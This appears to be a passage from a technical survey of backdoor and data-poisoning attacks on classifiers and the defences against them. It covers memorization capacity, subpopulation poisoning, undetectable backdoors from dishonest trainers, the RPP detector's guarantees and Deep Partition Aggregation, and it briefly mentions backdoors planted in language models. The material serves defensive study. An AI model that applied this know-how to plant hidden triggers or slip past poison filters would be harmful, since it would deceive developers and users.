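Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a classifier can give arbitrary labels without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. In their setting, a backdoor is possible only if the classifier has enough spare capacity to memorize a set of triggered inputs.

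For a linear classifier with d features, if ordinary inputs vary in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the earlier backdoor example, the trigger coordinate was zero for every clean point, so d was 3 and s was 2. The capacity was therefore at least 1, which made a backdoor possible. In the proof, the number of poisoned samples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models, although the proof concerns simpler classifiers that fit their training data perfectly.

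Manoj and Blum also compared the problem of removing enough poison to make training safe with that of learning a classifier that resists backdoors. They measure resistance by robust loss, the share of samples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted trigger. A robust spam filter, for example, has to recognise spam with or without the trigger. If the training set includes triggered spam labelled as legitimate, the filter cannot do this and also fit those labels. A high robust loss after training can therefore indicate that the training set contains poison, but it doesn't identify the poisoned samples. In a test on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the amount of poison.

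They proved that a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other:

- If a filter keeps nearly all the clean samples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a low robust loss, minimising that loss produces a robust classifier. The proof allows poison to make up as much as a third of the training set.
- If a learning method produces a robust classifier despite the poison, a defender can turn it into a filter. Intuitively, the classifier ignores the trigger, so its answers disagree with the poisoned labels. This proof allows poison to make up as much as a sixth of the training set, and the learning method has to tolerate twice the actual share.

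Because of that factor of two, the problems are only nearly equivalent. Under these conditions, a better training method would not let a defender avoid the difficulty of filtering. The proof assumes that the defender has plenty of clean data and knows which triggers are possible. It also assumes that every poisoned label is wrong, so it does not cover clean-label backdoors.

### Attacks on a subpopulation

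An attacker can also target a naturally occurring group, without using a trigger. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, grouped similar samples by their recorded attributes or by their features in a neural network, then added samples from one group with false labels. The attacker needed separate data from the same source but not the victim's training set. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images raised the error on one group to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same.

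These attacks are hard to filter because false labels can outnumber true ones within a group while remaining rare overall. Suppose a training set contains 50 genuine emails from a small charity, and an attacker adds 75 similar emails labelled as spam. Now 60% of this group has the false label, however large the rest of the dataset is. A neighbour vote would tend to relabel the genuine emails as spam, and a loss filter might discard them.

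Anyone who knew the correct labels could identify all 75 poisoned emails, so the total variation limit is not the obstacle here. The obstacle is that the defender has to learn those labels from data in which most are false. A few trusted emails from the charity would help, but the defender doesn't know which group to check.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, models whose predictions depend on nearby samples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, are inherently vulnerable to these attacks. They also found that TRIM, SEVER, activation clustering and spectral signatures had limited success against the attacks.

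Some groups are much easier to attack than others. On census records, adding one poisoned sample for every genuine member raised the error by 47 percentage points in the worst-affected group, but by an average of 15 points across the ten worst. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that large differences remained when the attacker could alter the samples' features as well as their labels.

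### Attackers who control training

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that someone who trains a model for others can hide a backdoor in it. The model looks just like an honestly trained one, but anyone with a secret key can make it misclassify any input by changing that input slightly. Checking that the trainer followed the correct procedure may not help, because the trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training.

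This result means that filtering the data cannot protect a customer from a dishonest trainer, who could plant the backdoor even if every training sample were clean. It does not prove that poisoned samples are undetectable, since an attacker who only adds data does not control the training procedure or its random numbers.

### RPP and its guarantees

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, presented their method as the first certified detector of poisoned training samples. Like MDTD, it relies on the observation that a trigger's effect usually survives small changes to the image. RPP works as follows:

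1. Train a preliminary model on the untrusted data.
2. Add random noise to a sample, and record the largest change in the probability of any class. Repeat this three times and average the results to get the sample's score.
3. Calculate the same score for 100 trusted clean samples.
4. Flag the sample if its score is no higher than the sixth-lowest trusted score.

The first guarantee limits the false positive rate. If a new clean sample is interchangeable with the trusted ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest six is 6/101, or about 5.9%.

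In the main experiments, however, the false positive rate reached 31.2%. One likely reason is that the preliminary model had been trained on the samples being checked but not on the trusted ones, so the two groups' scores were not interchangeable. When Lin and colleagues used held-out images for both the trusted set and the test, the false positive rate stayed within the limit.

The second guarantee concerns the true positive rate. It states that RPP will detect a poisoned sample if the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, is at least

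R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here, σ is the noise level, ζ is the detection threshold, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The model gives the attacker's label probability p on the triggered sample and at most q on the noisy sample without the trigger.

The published proof establishes the converse of a detection guarantee. It shows that if a sample's score is at most ζ, its trigger must be at least R in size. RPP will therefore miss smaller triggers, but it may not catch larger ones. If σ is 1, p is 0.99, ζ is 0.2 and q is 0.1, then R is about 2.1, so a trigger of size 3 should be detectable. But if noise disrupts that trigger and reduces the probability of the attacker's label from 0.99 to 0.1, the score is at least 0.89, which is above the threshold, and RPP misses the sample. Most real triggers may be less fragile, but the proof does not rule this case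 out.

RPP can still be useful as an ordinary filter, particularly when some classes are much larger than others. Lin and colleagues tested ten backdoors on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was up to 200 times as large as each of the other nine. The table gives average true and false positive rates.

| Largest class ÷ smallest class | RPP | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
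| 1 | 94.9%, 9.1% | 65.4%, 8.3% | 65.6%, 11.3% |
| 100 | 71.3%, 13.2% | 24.0%, 7.6% | 14.8%, 2.3% |
| 200 | 59.2%, 13.0% | 4.8%, 3.0% | 0.1%, 1.8% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on patterns within each class, which are hard to estimate when a class has few samples. RPP scores samples individually, so it lost less accuracy, but it still missed about 40% of the poison at the most extreme imbalance.

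Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who used a weaker trigger and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

### Limiting the damage without finding the poison

Some training methods guarantee that a small number of poisoned samples cannot change a prediction, even though the methods do not identify those samples. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, divides the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a group based only on that sample, so adding one sample does not move any others. The models then vote on every input.

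Each added sample can affect only one model. In the worst case, m poisoned samples take m votes from the winning class and give them to the runner-up. If the winner originally had a votes and the runner-up had b, the prediction cannot change as long as

a − m > b + m, or a − b > 2m.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph: 32 for "dog", 10 for "wolf" and eight for other classes. At worst, ten poisoned samples would change the result to 22 votes for "dog" and 20 for "wolf", so "dog" would still win. Eleven could produce a tie. Altering an existing sample may move it from one group to another and affect two models, in which case it counts as two poisoned samples.

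Unlike the minimax bound for outlier filters, this guarantee applies to neural networks and doesn't require the clean data. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole method, because it depends only on how many votes the attacker can change.

The method lowers accuracy because each model trains on less data. With 50 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on only 1,000 images. In tests by Lin and colleagues with 50 groups and nine flipped labels, the method could guarantee a correct answer for 56.2% of images when the classes were equal in size, but only 14.8% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

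Voting limits the influence of rare genuine samples as well as poisoned ones, which is a problem. If only ten training images show an unusual breed of dog, at most ten of the 50 models were trained on one. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many of the features a model needs to generalise well appear in only a few training samples, so a method that ignores anything rare enough to be poison will also lose some of those features.

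Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models using 250 poisoned samples. To guarantee a prediction against that many added samples, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 501 models, each on a small part of the data.
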